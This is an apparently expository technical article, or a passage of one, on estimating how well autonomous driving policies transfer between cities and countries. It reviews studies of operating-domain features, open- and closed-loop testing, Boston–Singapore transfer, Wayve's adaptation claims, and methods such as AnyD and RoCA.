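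The developer needs only the frequencies from the new place, not labelled images. But a long list of features produces too many contexts to test. Ten features with five values each would give almost ten million combinations.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to choose the features based on the data. It first picks the feature with the highest mutual information with the errors, meaning the one whose value most reduces uncertainty about them. It then adds features one at a time, subtracting from each candidate's score the information it shares with features already chosen. To decide how many to keep, they split the test data in half 50 times and predicted the error in one half from the other. Three features gave the best predictions, with an average error of 0.63%.

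The network was Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, and the task was to find pedestrians in BDD100K, the American driving dataset. The three features were the brightness of the image, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and whether the scene was a city street, a residential area or a highway. Dividing brightness into ten levels gave 60 contexts. The method used an assumed miss rate of 100% for any context with no test examples.

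They measured the error rates on 10,000 images, then used the other 70,000 to form four new domains, split by day or night and by small or large groups of pedestrians. The detector found 47% to 87% of pedestrians, depending on the domain. For pedestrians outside the road, the predictions were off by 0.5 to 2 percentage points according to the paper's summary, or up to 2.5 according to its results section. For pedestrians in the road, they were off by 2 to 5 points. The prediction for large groups in the road at night was much further off, but that domain contained only one image. All the predictions for pedestrians in the road were too pessimistic, which is the safer direction. The test set had only 484 such pedestrians, compared with 11,169 outside the road, so more contexts were untested and counted as certain failures.

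These results show that reweighting can work when the frequencies change but the dataset stays the same. To test a move abroad, O'Brien and colleagues used the American error rates to predict results on two other datasets, JAAD, from North America and Europe, and Cityscapes, from Germany. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points in most cases, and on Cityscapes they were too optimistic. If a developer expects a detector to find 80% of pedestrians and it finds 70%, it misses 50% more pedestrians than expected.

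Error rates within the same context evidently changed between datasets, although different cameras may again be part of the reason. A developer who relied on those three features would still have been too confident about Germany.

### What has followed it

*Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaced the list of features with the network's own embedding. The researchers divided the embedding into regions and used labelled images from home to measure how often the network was right in each. They then counted how many unlabelled images from the new dataset fell into each region, classing those outside the tested range as "unknown". In one test on JAAD, the method predicted that the network would fail on 10% of images and classed another 11% as unknown. The true failure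 rate was 12%.

The new method gave the best predictions in 13 of 15 tests, some of which used images of skin lesions or animals. In six of the 15, the researchers could not run the 2021 method because the images lacked the descriptions it needed. The improvement was slight on Cityscapes, where the task was to tell whether a small cropped image showed a pedestrian. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.984 to 0.985 for one network and from 0.964 to 0.984 for another, but fell from 0.956 to 0.947 for a third. The method also lacks the main advantage of a list, because a region of an embedding has no name that an engineer could look up on a map.

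Other researchers estimate performance from the network's outputs. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter each image slightly and check whether an object detector still draws its boxes in the same places. In controlled experiments, their score agreed with label-based measures more than 90% of the time. The score could still be misleading in a new country, because a detector that consistently misidentifies an unfamiliar object would look reliable. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common family of output-based methods tends to overestimate performance when conditions change, and proposes a correction.

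All these methods estimate how well a network perceives or classifies things, but a car can detect every vehicle at a junction and still fail to give way to the right one.

### Human categories and the network's categories

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object to relying heavily on such lists, because a network may not respond to the distinctions that people make. Fog is difficult for human drivers but not necessarily for a network. They also cite an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. A developer could cover every listed condition for urban roads without thinking to add murals. Ryan and McDermid warn that refining the list or collecting more data will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence.

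Counting examples can create the same false confidence. Hodge and colleagues point out that a network may fail to learn a particular traffic sign because the developer chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The sign is in the data, so it would count as covered.

The categories don't have to match the network's own, as long as they predict its failures, and developers can test whether they do. The 2021 experiment on pedestrians tested this. Image brightness was the most informative feature, while weather, a standard entry in every ODD, was not among the top six. This supports Ryan and McDermid's suspicion that human intuition is a poor guide to what matters. It also suggests that developers should keep the vocabulary but choose the entries by their effect on the network's errors.

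That remedy works only for features someone has thought to record. The error on Cityscapes suggests that the American list was missing something important, but no one could tell from the list what it was. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find out where it works, then using the gaps in the safety analysis. Embedding maps could help, since engineers can look at the images whose outcome is "unknown" and try to work out what they have in common. But someone still has to translate the network's distinctions into terms a safety engineer can use, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is.

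Traffic law is an exception because people wrote it in human categories, so a developer can compare two countries' traffic codes without knowing how the network represents a junction.

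## Testing how the same policy behaves in two countries

A developer can also leave the inputs aside and measure how the driving itself changes. The developer runs one policy in both countries, scores it the same way in each, and treats the difference as the distance:

loss = score in the source country − score in the target country.

This loss is specific to one policy and one score. Differences that don't affect the driving, such as the colour of postboxes, don't change it, but a change of rules can. If the policy from Yonkers runs red lights in New York City, a score that counts red-light violations will fall, even though the images are identical. However, to measure the loss, the developer needs recordings, a simulation or a test car from the target country, and the score has to penalise whatever goes wrong there.

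### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the policy uses recorded sensor data to plan a path, which the developer compares with what the human driver did. The plan doesn't affect the next input, which comes from the recording of the human's drive. The tests of SparseDrive in three districts of Singapore were open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the policy's plan, so each action affects the next input. This requires a simulator or a real car.

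Suppose a policy steers one degree too far to the left at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its planned path is 17 cm off after one second and 52 cm off after three. The average error at one, two and three seconds is 35 cm, which is less than SparseDrive's 61 cm in its home city of Boston. In the next frame of the recording, the car is back in the middle of the lane, so the error doesn't accumulate. On a real road, the car would drift 17 cm every second. With 80 cm of space on each side, it would cross the lane marking in less than five seconds unless the policy corrected the drift.

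A policy trained by imitation may have little practice correcting its own mistakes, so its errors can compound. Let ε be the probability of a new mistake in each frame and T the number of frames. The expected number of bad frames is about εT in open loop. In closed loop, it is about εT²/2 if the policy never recovers and εT is small. With ε = 0.001 and ten seconds of driving at ten frames per second, that is 0.1 bad frames in open loop and about 5 in closed loop. If the policy recovers from each mistake within ten frames, the closed-loop number is about 1. A policy that recovers at home but not abroad could therefore have five times as many bad frames abroad, even if its open-loop error is the same in both countries.

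*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap with policies trained on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of recorded driving. It ran the policies in closed-loop simulations of different lengths. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the path a policy plans at one time.

The gap is attributed to unfamiliar images, which weaken perception before planning begins, and to the training objective. The objective rewards matching a whole recorded path, but a car in use follows only the beginning of each plan before planning again, and other road users react to the car. Adjusting the network's internal features recovered much of the loss from unfamiliar images, but the mismatch between the training objective and actual driving remained. This suggests that a policy may be easier to adapt to new scenery than to traffic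 that responds differently. However, the unfamiliar images came from a different simulator, and a new country might be harder to adapt to.

Simulators also differ from real roads in their sensor readings, vehicle dynamics and surroundings. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to overcome these differences. The researchers trained a policy in a simulator and then ran it, without further training, on a one-fifth-scale truck on two continents. A separate network first reduced each camera image to "road" and "not road", which removed most differences in texture, lighting and weather, but also removed signs and lane markings. The truck could follow a road and turn on command, but the test does not show whether the policy could obey a foreign traffic code.

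### The score at home

The loss also depends on the score in the source country, which may be too high. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test scenes came from different places, and trained new versions of several models. They compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the old versions had often trained on other drives past the same spot.

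The new versions of the three models that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower than the old ones on a scale from 0 to 100. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the score fell by 6.9 points where a drive in the old training data had passed the same place in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of its plans that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Some of the old versions drew roads outside the cameras' view, evidently because they had memorized them.

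A policy can therefore lose several points by moving to new streets in its own city. When Poh and colleagues left all of Pittsburgh out of the training data, DiffusionDrive and another model, LTF, each lost about 11 points there. Memorization of places could explain much of this loss. In the comparison of old and new versions, the difference in Pittsburgh was larger where a training drive had passed than where none had, by 13.4 points for DiffusionDrive and 8.7 for LTF.

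In an earlier study, Löwens and colleagues also left out Pittsburgh but found no drop for a third model, and concluded that memory was an unlikely explanation. Their test included artificially re-rendered scenes, where the model's memory may have been less useful. Until this disagreement is resolved, a developer should measure the home score on streets that are absent from the training data. Otherwise the drop in score abroad will include any advantage the model gained from remembering streets at home, which is unrelated to the change of country.

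*CityGen* (2026) notes that in the standard procedure for the nuScenes dataset, policies are trained and tested on both Boston and Singapore, so the usual score doesn't show how a policy would do in a new city. It proposes training on all the Singapore scenes and testing on all the Boston scenes instead.

### Erasing a pedestrian

A policy may avoid hitting a pedestrian because it recognised the danger, or because it was already planning to stop short. Both policies get the same score at home, but the second may fail abroad if street conditions lead it to drive further. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these policies apart and tested whether results from one city hold in another.

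The study covered six released policies. LTF and DiffusionDrive use a front camera and the car's own motion, and DiffusionDriveV2 adds lidar. SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 are vision-language-action models, which build a driving policy on a network that handles images and text. The main test used nuScenes frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, 88 from Boston and 148 from Singapore.

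The policies planned 2.5 seconds of driving from each original frame (O), from a copy with the pedestrian removed (R), and from a copy darkened and tinted to resemble night (N). A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all the originals, 8.5% of the copies with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones. If D(X, Y) is the average distance between two plans at the same moments, the two displacements are

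F = D(X_O, X_R) and I = D(X_O, X_N).

The faithfulness displacement, F, measures how far the pedestrian moves the plan, and the interference displacement, I, measures how far the change in lighting moves it. Yang and colleagues consider the lighting irrelevant to the correct plan, so F should be much larger than I.

They built five "exams" on these plans:

- Exposure is the length of the planned path divided by the length of the human driver's path. They report the median over all frames.
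- Hazard sensitivity uses only cases in which the plan without the pedestrian would pass within one metre of where the pedestrian was. It averages four changes that result from showing the pedestrian: whether the plan avoids a collision, the smallest gap, the time until the gap falls below one metre, and the average gap. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that seeing the pedestrian makes the plan safer.
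- Scaling is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the deceleration needed to stop in time.
- Specificity uses cases in which the pedestrian requires no reaction. It equals exp(−F / 0.5 m), which is 1 if the plan doesn't change and 0.37 if it moves by half a metre.
- Lighting is the average F divided by the average I. A value below 1 means that the darkening moved the plan further than the pedestrian did.

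The table shows the results for both cities together.

| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
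| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

No policy planned much better when it could see the pedestrian. Hazard sensitivity was 0.57 when the researchers replaced the plan with the human driver's recorded path. DiffusionDrive rarely reached the pedestrian, mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as the human. Retraining it to drive at a normal pace abroad could make it reach the pedestrian more often.

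DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the darkened images, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster. Careful drivers slow down at night, so the darkness does not justify these increases.

A further test used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so Yang and colleagues also gave the policies false speeds of 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded position. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if including the pedestrian shifted the plan and increased its average clearance, each by at least half a metre. Only 15 cases (1.9%) met both conditions. The false speeds may have contributed to this low rate, because a policy that compares successive images could detect that the car was not moving.

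### What carried over from Boston to Singapore

Before computing any results for Singapore, Yang and colleagues used the Boston results to make seven predictions and fixed the rules for judging them. The test covers five of the six policies. The sixth, Alpamayo 1.5, replaced an older NVIDIA model after the predictions were fixed, and the researchers measured it in both cities together, so its results can't count as a test of the predictions.

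| Prediction | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|
| The lighting ratio is below 1 for every policy | Held |
| Hazard sensitivity is below 0.15 for every policy, even at the upper confidence limit | Failed for DiffusionDrive (limit 0.18) and DiffusionDriveV2 (0.20) |
| The order for exposure carries over, with SimLingo highest and DiffusionDrive lowest | Held, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| The order for specificity carries over, with SimLingo lowest | Held, with a rank correlation of 0.60 |
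| More than 70% of the values stay within their Boston confidence intervals | Failed, at 60% |
| Policies change less between cities if lighting and pedestrians move their plans in more unrelated directions | Failed, with a correlation of −0.90 in the opposite direction |
| SimLingo collides most, at rates within 3 points of each other with and without the pedestrian visible | Held, with a gap of 2.7 points |

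The evidence for specificity is weaker than the evidence for exposure. A random order of five policies would give a rank correlation of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time, but at least 0.60 17.5% of the time. The specificity prediction also required SimLingo to come last, which reduces the probability of it succeeding by chance to about 9%.

The 60% figure means that 9 of the 15 values stayed within their intervals. Because both samples are small, some values would have fallen outside even if the cities were identical, but about 13 should have stayed inside if the frames were independent. The values therefore appear to have changed between the cities, although the order of the policies changed less. A developer could use such a test in Boston to help choose a policy for Singapore, but not to predict how often that policy will come close to a pedestrian there.

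Leaderboards were a poor guide to that choice. Yang and colleagues ranked the six policies by how often they stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from a pedestrian in the NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. This ranking correlated at 0.09 with the NAVSIM leaderboard and at 0.43 with open-loop error on nuScenes. Removing the pedestrian changed the open-loop error by at most 0.07 m, so that error hardly depends on whether a policy detects the pedestrian.

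Specificity in Boston correlated with the Singapore ranking at 0.83. A simple count of planned collisions with pedestrians on the nuScenes frames, which requires no edited images, reached 0.81. With only six policies, this difference means little. The advantage of the exams is that they help explain why a policy comes close to pedestrians.

The ranking of policies can also change in closed-loop testing. On NAVSIM's Singapore scenes, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.65 and DiffusionDrive scored 0.54. In Zhao and colleagues' closed-loop simulations with reacting traffic, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 32 and DiffusionDrive scored 45, although the scenes were different.

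Some of the exams need little data. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to show that lighting affects every policy more than the pedestrian does, and that 40 usually give a stable order for specificity. Hazard sensitivity, the property that matters most for safety, needs the most data, from 57 to more than 1,300 frames depending on the policy, because few frames require a reaction.

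The study has other limits. It is open-loop, so a policy could not correct its plan in a later frame. The editing left traces, which could account for 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. City, country and driving side changed together, so one cannot tell which of them changed the values.

Most of the policies had also trained on data from Singapore. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 had trained on NAVSIM, where 6.1% of the training scenes come from Singapore, according to Poh and colleagues' figures. AutoVLA had trained on data from both nuScenes and nuPlan, the larger dataset from which NAVSIM is drawn. The study therefore shows how well a measurement in one city predicts behaviour in another, which is easier than predicting behaviour in a country the policy has never encountered.

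### Boston and Singapore in closed loop

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested zero-shot transfer between the same two cities in closed loop. They trained one policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston and another in 3,200 from Singapore. Each policy then drove in nine-second simulations of both cities, receiving the positions of lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles directly instead of camera images. The table shows how often a vehicle reached its goal in time.

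| Trained in | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

The Boston policy lost 13.5 percentage points when moved to Singapore, while the Singapore policy lost 18.8 when moved to Boston. They also failed in different ways. In Singapore, the Boston policy left the road in 36% of drives and collided in 4%. In Boston, the Singapore policy left the road in 27% of drives, collided in 11%, and ran out of time in another 33%. Wang and colleagues link some of the Boston policy's failures to Singapore's narrower lanes. A developer moving a policy to Singapore would therefore learn more from the types of failure than from the overall loss.

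Some crashes clearly resulted from the change of driving side. In one Boston scene, a vehicle driven by the Singapore policy drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another vehicle head-on after 3.6 seconds. But when Wang and colleagues mirrored the map of the target city, the Boston policy's success rate rose by only 1.7 points and the Singapore policy's by 1.5. These small gains suggest that road layout and traffic caused most of the loss. This is a cleaner test of mirroring than the steering experiment on Australian highways, because these policies had no mirrored signs or text to misread.

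Neither policy performed well even in the country where it was developed. In Singapore, the local policy reached the goal 55.5% of the time, compared with 88% for paths reconstructed from the human recordings. A policy trained on far more data might lose less performance when moved to another country, or might lose it for other reasons.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, found almost no loss with a different kind of training. Their policies learned without human recordings, by practising against copies of themselves and scripted traffic on maps from several datasets. The simulator varied the traffic, the vehicles' handling and the rewards between episodes. The researchers trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each on five targets. The results depended much more on where they tested a policy than on where they had trained it.

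In Singapore, a policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism, a measure of how closely its driving resembles human driving. A policy whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Wu and colleagues conclude that the American policy had learned to follow the direction of the lanes instead of always keeping right. Their policies get this direction from the map, whereas a policy that uses only cameras would have to work it out from images of the street.

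The realism score may also change little when a policy performs much worse. In Wang and colleagues' test, which uses a similar score, the Boston policy's realism in Singapore was only 0.02 below the local policy's, although its success rate was 13 points lower. Wu and colleagues' safety score also varied little with the training maps, but the other vehicles in that test repeated recorded movements and could not react. Each combination of policy and target had only about 100 scenes.

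Practice in simulation alone is not enough. When Wang and colleagues had their Boston policy practise against copies of itself in Boston, it improved in Singapore but remained far behind policies that had practised on Singapore's map. The greater variety in Wu and colleagues' simulator may explain why their policies moved so easily, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Why A to B can be harder than B to A

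Moving from Singapore to Boston reduced performance more than moving from Boston to Singapore, and open-loop tests also suggest that Boston is the harder target. *ExpertAD* (2025), which trained policies in each city and tested them in the other, reports higher errors in Boston. *RoCA* (2025), a method for adapting policies, also includes tests in both directions.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, examined how driving policies transfer between Waymo's public driving data and the Boston part of nuPlan. They used five learning algorithms, each with and without an added network that predicts how soon the car will crash or leave the road. They trained the resulting ten kinds of policy on 5,000 scenes from each dataset and tested them in closed-loop simulation on 1,000 scenes from each. They conclude that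 policies trained on Waymo data transfer better than those trained on nuPlan data. The table shows the average success rates, calculated from their results for the ten kinds.

| Trained on | Success on Waymo scenes | Success on nuPlan scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 84.7% | 68.0% |
| nuPlan | 72.1% | 74.7% |

Whether these averages support the conclusion depends on which comparison is used. Compared with the local policies, the Waymo policies scored 6.7 points lower on nuPlan scenes and the nuPlan policies scored 12.6 points lower on Waymo scenes, so the Waymo policies transferred better by this measure. But compared with their own home scores, the Waymo policies lost 16.7 points and the nuPlan policies lost only 2.6. The two comparisons give different results because the home scores are so different. In the Boston–Singapore test, the home scores were almost equal and both comparisons gave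 the same result.

The algorithms also differ widely, which the averages don't show. With OnCRPO, the nuPlan policy succeeded in 90% of Waymo scenes, more than the local policy's 82%. The Waymo policy succeeded in 75% of nuPlan scenes, compared with 92% for the local policy.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that Waymo's data is more diverse and therefore prepares a policy better for other places. Its scenes contain more vehicles on average (85 against 52) and more intersections, although the nuPlan scenes contain almost twice as many pedestrians. Both sets of scenes also largely tested American driving, so the result shows that a policy can transfer better in one direction than the other, but not the added effect of crossing a national border.

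These results mean that generalisation distance, measured by a policy's behaviour, is not a distance in the mathematical sense, which must be the same in both directions and never negative. The losses between Boston and Singapore differ by direction, and a loss can also be negative. One Waymo policy, trained with an algorithm called CPO and the added safety network, succeeded in 83% of nuPlan scenes, compared with 78% for the local policy, a loss of minus 5 points.

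A mathematical distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B, but performance losses in driving policies may not. Suppose that a policy trained in Germany loses 2 points in Austria, and a policy trained in Austria loses 2 points in Switzerland. The German policy could still lose 10 points in Switzerland, because only the Austrian policy was trained on mountain roads. A developer therefore has to test each policy in each target country, rather than add up losses from a chain of neighbouring countries or use a result in one direction to predict the other.

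## What it takes to adapt a policy to a new country

A policy that drives badly on its first day abroad might recover after a week of training on local data, or it might need years of data. Distance can therefore also mean the amount of work that restores the policy's performance, its adaptation cost. Let H be the policy's score at home and A(n) its score in the target country after training on n hours of driving from there. If the developer accepts a shortfall of δ, then

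adaptation cost = smallest n for which A(n) ≥ H − δ.

Suppose a policy scores 90 at home and 60 in each of two other countries. In the first, most of the loss comes from the position of the traffic lights. A hundred hours of local data, which contain thousands of traffic lights, raise the score to 88. In the second, the loss comes from many rarer differences, and 100 hours raise the score only to 65. If δ is 3, adaptation takes at most 100 hours in the first country and more than 100 in the second, although the zero-shot loss was 30 points in both.

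A developer can budget for hours of driving more easily than for a Wasserstein distance. But hours of driving are a suitable measure only for a policy that learns from driving. Adapting a policy that follows written rules mostly takes engineers' time.

### Wayve's move to the United States

The best-known figures come from Wayve, which first developed its policy in Britain and expanded to the United States in October 2024. According to the company's March 2025 press release, reprinted by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks brought the policy close to its British performance in cities and on highways. A few cars could collect that much data, which is about nine hours a day. The policy had to learn to drive on the right, read American signs, turn right on red, merge onto freeways and turn left across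 oncoming traffic.

EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* describes how the policy's performance changed as it trained on American data. The policy performed poorly before this training. Its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of data, and the magazine reports a fortyfold improvement after another 400 hours.

Neither account defines "performance". It could be the average distance between interventions by the safety driver, in which case a fortyfold gain might mean going from 1 km to 40 km, or from 25 km to 1,000 km. The gain could also be relative to either the first day or the level after 100 hours. If the policy ended near its British level, it started at about one fortieth of that level in the first case and about one two-hundredth in the second. Either way, the zero-shot loss was very large, yet Wayve needed only 500 hours to remove most of it.

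The two accounts also differ on whether the policy recovered fully. It was "approaching" the British level according to the press release, but reached parity according to a caption in EV Magazine. If the press release is right, 500 hours was enough to adapt the policy only if "approaching" means within the shortfall δ, and Wayve didn't state a δ.

Wayve then tested the policy in Germany, where, without fine-tuning, it performed three times as well as it had at first in the United States. If both comparisons use the same measure, and the fortyfold gain is relative to the first day, this is 3/40 of the British level, or 7.5%. Wayve attributes the better start to more varied training data. But the American data had also taught the policy to drive on the right, which alone would have made Germany easier. To separate the two explanations, Wayve would also have to test a policy trained only on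 British data in Germany.

The press release also says that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in each country more than training on local data alone. If so, adapting a policy to a new country need not make it worse in its original country. Adapting to a new vehicle also takes data. On a different car, performance improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from that car.

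Wayve's figures for Japan, as EVMagz reports them, are even harder to convert into a distance. Performance doubled within a month with "only 1% locally collected data", and within three months Wayve had a single model for all its markets that used 2% Japanese data. How much data these percentages represent depends on the size of the dataset, since 1% is 100 hours if the total is 10,000 hours and 10,000 hours if it is a million. Wayve also reported gains of up to 275% in Japan and 150% in Britain after optimisation. These gains multiply the earlier scores by 3.75 and 2.5, so the Japanese factor is only 1.5 times the British one. The rest of the Japanese gain may have nothing to do with learning about Japan.

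All these numbers come from a company that sells its software to carmakers. They are plausible, and they suggest that a policy with broad training can learn common local habits quickly. An outsider can't use them to compare countries without knowing the measure, the routes and the number of interventions.

### Ninety cities and the meaning of "no data"

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the company also drove one model in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days that year, without retraining it for any region. Wayve's test cars had never driven the model in 62% of the cities. The training set contained only sparse data from carmakers or other companies for 47% of the cities, and no data for 14%, or about 13 cities. By June the model had driven for over 10,000 hours under supervision, half of them in dense urban areas.

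The post gives no score for any city. Driving in 90 cities with a safety driver shows that the model could operate there under supervision, but not how often the driver intervened. With 10,000 hours of driving, Wayve could probably have compared intervention rates between the 13 cities without data and the others. That would have been one of the largest published zero-shot tests.

A city without data may also be close to one with plenty of data. Slides by Wayve give Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of cities with no data. Minato is probably the ward in central Tokyo, and Wayve's fleet collects training data in Tokyo. A policy that wasn't trained on Minato's streets may still have learned Japanese signs, traffic law and driving habits from data collected elsewhere in the city. Testing a policy in such a place is useful, because Poh and colleagues' results show that new streets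 alone can lower a policy's score by several points, but it doesn't measure the distance to a new country.

By 2026 the tour had passed 500 cities. A funding announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, calls this driving "zero-shot", which it defines as having no fine-tuning for the specific city. It also mentions training data from over 70 countries. A stricter definition of zero-shot requires that the policy has not trained on any data from the place where it is tested. Tests in most of the 90 cities in the first part of the tour would not meet that definition.

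Wayve's first public taxi service is in London, its home city, where it has trained its technology since 2018, according to Uber (2026). Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reports that the service started with 15 cars and could not yet make airport trips. London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) describes TfL's approval as a one-year trial for up to 15 vehicles.

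Every car has a licensed driver, who is legally responsible for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since 15 May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage. "British-level performance" in Wayve's figures therefore describes a system that still carries passengers only under supervision, and a policy could match it abroad without being ready to drive there unsupervised.

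### Telling the policy where it is

A developer can also add the location to the policy's input. AnyD, the 2023 model by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, was an early attempt to do this with real driving data from several cities. Its inputs are a front-camera image, the car's speed, a route command and the name of the city.

A network first turns the image into 512 channels, each a coarse map of where some visual pattern appears. The model also stores a region embedding for each city, a list of 512 numbers that it learns during training. An attention module combines this embedding with the image features. The module has three parts, called heads, and each head h produces a weight z for every channel k and one weight α for itself. The model then rescales the image features:

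new channel k = (sum over h of α_h × z_hk) × old channel k.

If one channel responds to a kerb on the left and another to a kerb on the right, the network could strengthen the first in Singapore and the second in Boston. The rest of the network, which predicts the car's position at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds, can apply what it learns in one city to another.

Turns are much rarer than driving straight ahead, and some cities have far less data than others. Zhu and colleagues therefore added two contrastive losses, which are training penalties that compare right and wrong answers. The model predicts a path for every route command, even though the driver followed only one. Let D_c be the distance between the human's path and the prediction for command c, and c* the command the driver followed. The loss is

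loss = −log[ exp(−D_c* / τ) / Σ_c exp(−D_c / τ) ],

where τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between near and distant paths. It is small when the prediction for the correct command is much closer to the human's path than the others are. For example, on a recorded left turn it penalises a model whose path for "turn right" also goes left. The other loss makes the head weights α similar for scenes from the same city and different for scenes from different cities.

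The researchers trained and tested AnyD on data from ten American cities and Singapore. Its average position error was 1.05 m, compared with 1.16 m for their planner without city information or the contrastive losses. Simply attaching the region embedding to the image features helped little, reducing the error to 1.14 m. The attention module made better use of the embedding and reduced the error to 1.09 m, and the two losses accounted for the rest of the improvement.

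Adding a location label reduced the error in Singapore from 1.10 m to 1.03 m, less than the average improvement, although Singapore should have benefited most as the only one of the cities with left-hand traffic. An older method without location did slightly better, at 1.01 m. The label may add little because oncoming cars on the other side already make a street in Singapore look different from one in Boston. Adding unlabelled YouTube videos from each city helped more, reducing AnyD's error in Singapore to 0.94 m. A method that used such videos without location reached 0.95 m.

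In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an earlier planner, though success rates remained low. The tests included left-hand traffic and towns with different driving habits. Some of the improvement in driving score probably came from other changes to the network, because the researchers' planner also beat the earlier one on real data before they added location.

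These results don't show what it would take to move AnyD to a new country, because all 11 cities were in its training data. A twelfth city would need its own region embedding, a set of 512 numbers that the developer would have to learn from local driving. For London, the developer could start with Singapore's embedding, since both cities have left-hand traffic, but that embedding would also include whatever else the model had learned about Singapore. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work could add explicit local traffic rules.

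### How much a little local data recovers

*RoCA*, a method from Qualcomm's research laboratory, comes closer to measuring adaptation cost, because its tests use different amounts of data from the target city. It works with an existing end-to-end network, which summarises the car's situation as a list of numbers called a token. RoCA learns 112 groups of 64 reference tokens and pairs each token with a path from human driving. For a new scene with token e, it selects the most suitable group and combines the paths in it:

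predicted path = average path of the group + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ W.

Here B stands for the group's reference tokens and W for their paths, measured as departures from the average. The function κ gives the similarity of two tokens, from 0 to 1. This is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty:

variance = κ(e, e) − κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ κ(B, e) + noise.

With a single reference token and no noise, the variance is 1 − κ², where κ is the similarity between the new scene and the reference. The variance is 0.19 if κ is 0.9 and 0.99 if κ is 0.1.

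The developer can use the variance to pick the scenes in the new city that are most worth training on. The table shows the average error, in metres, of the paths SparseDrive planned when it moved between Boston and Singapore. "Ordinary" means standard fine-tuning on randomly chosen scenes, and "RoCA" means the method guided the training and chose the scenes.

| Move and method | No target data | 5% | 10% | 15% | All |
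|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore, ordinary | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.544 |
| Boston to Singapore, RoCA | 0.791 | 0.673 | 0.604 | 0.561 | 0.492 |
| Singapore to Boston, ordinary | 1.014 | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.711 | 0.671 |
| Singapore to Boston, RoCA | 0.886 | 0.617 | 0.554 | 0.513 | 0.511 |

If a developer requires an error of at most 0.7 m in Singapore, RoCA can meet that requirement with 5% of the local training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet it with 15% of the data, but does with all of it. The same network therefore needs more than three times as much local data for the same move when it is trained with ordinary fine-tuning instead of RoCA.

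The direction of transfer also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first 5% of the data achieved 72% of the possible improvement in Boston but only 4% in Singapore, even though Boston had seemed further away because its zero-shot error was higher.

How much fine-tuning helps also depends on the network. Fine-tuning on all the Singapore data reduced SparseDrive's error by 40%, but it reduced the error of VAD, another end-to-end network, by only 4%, from 1.245 m to 1.193 m.

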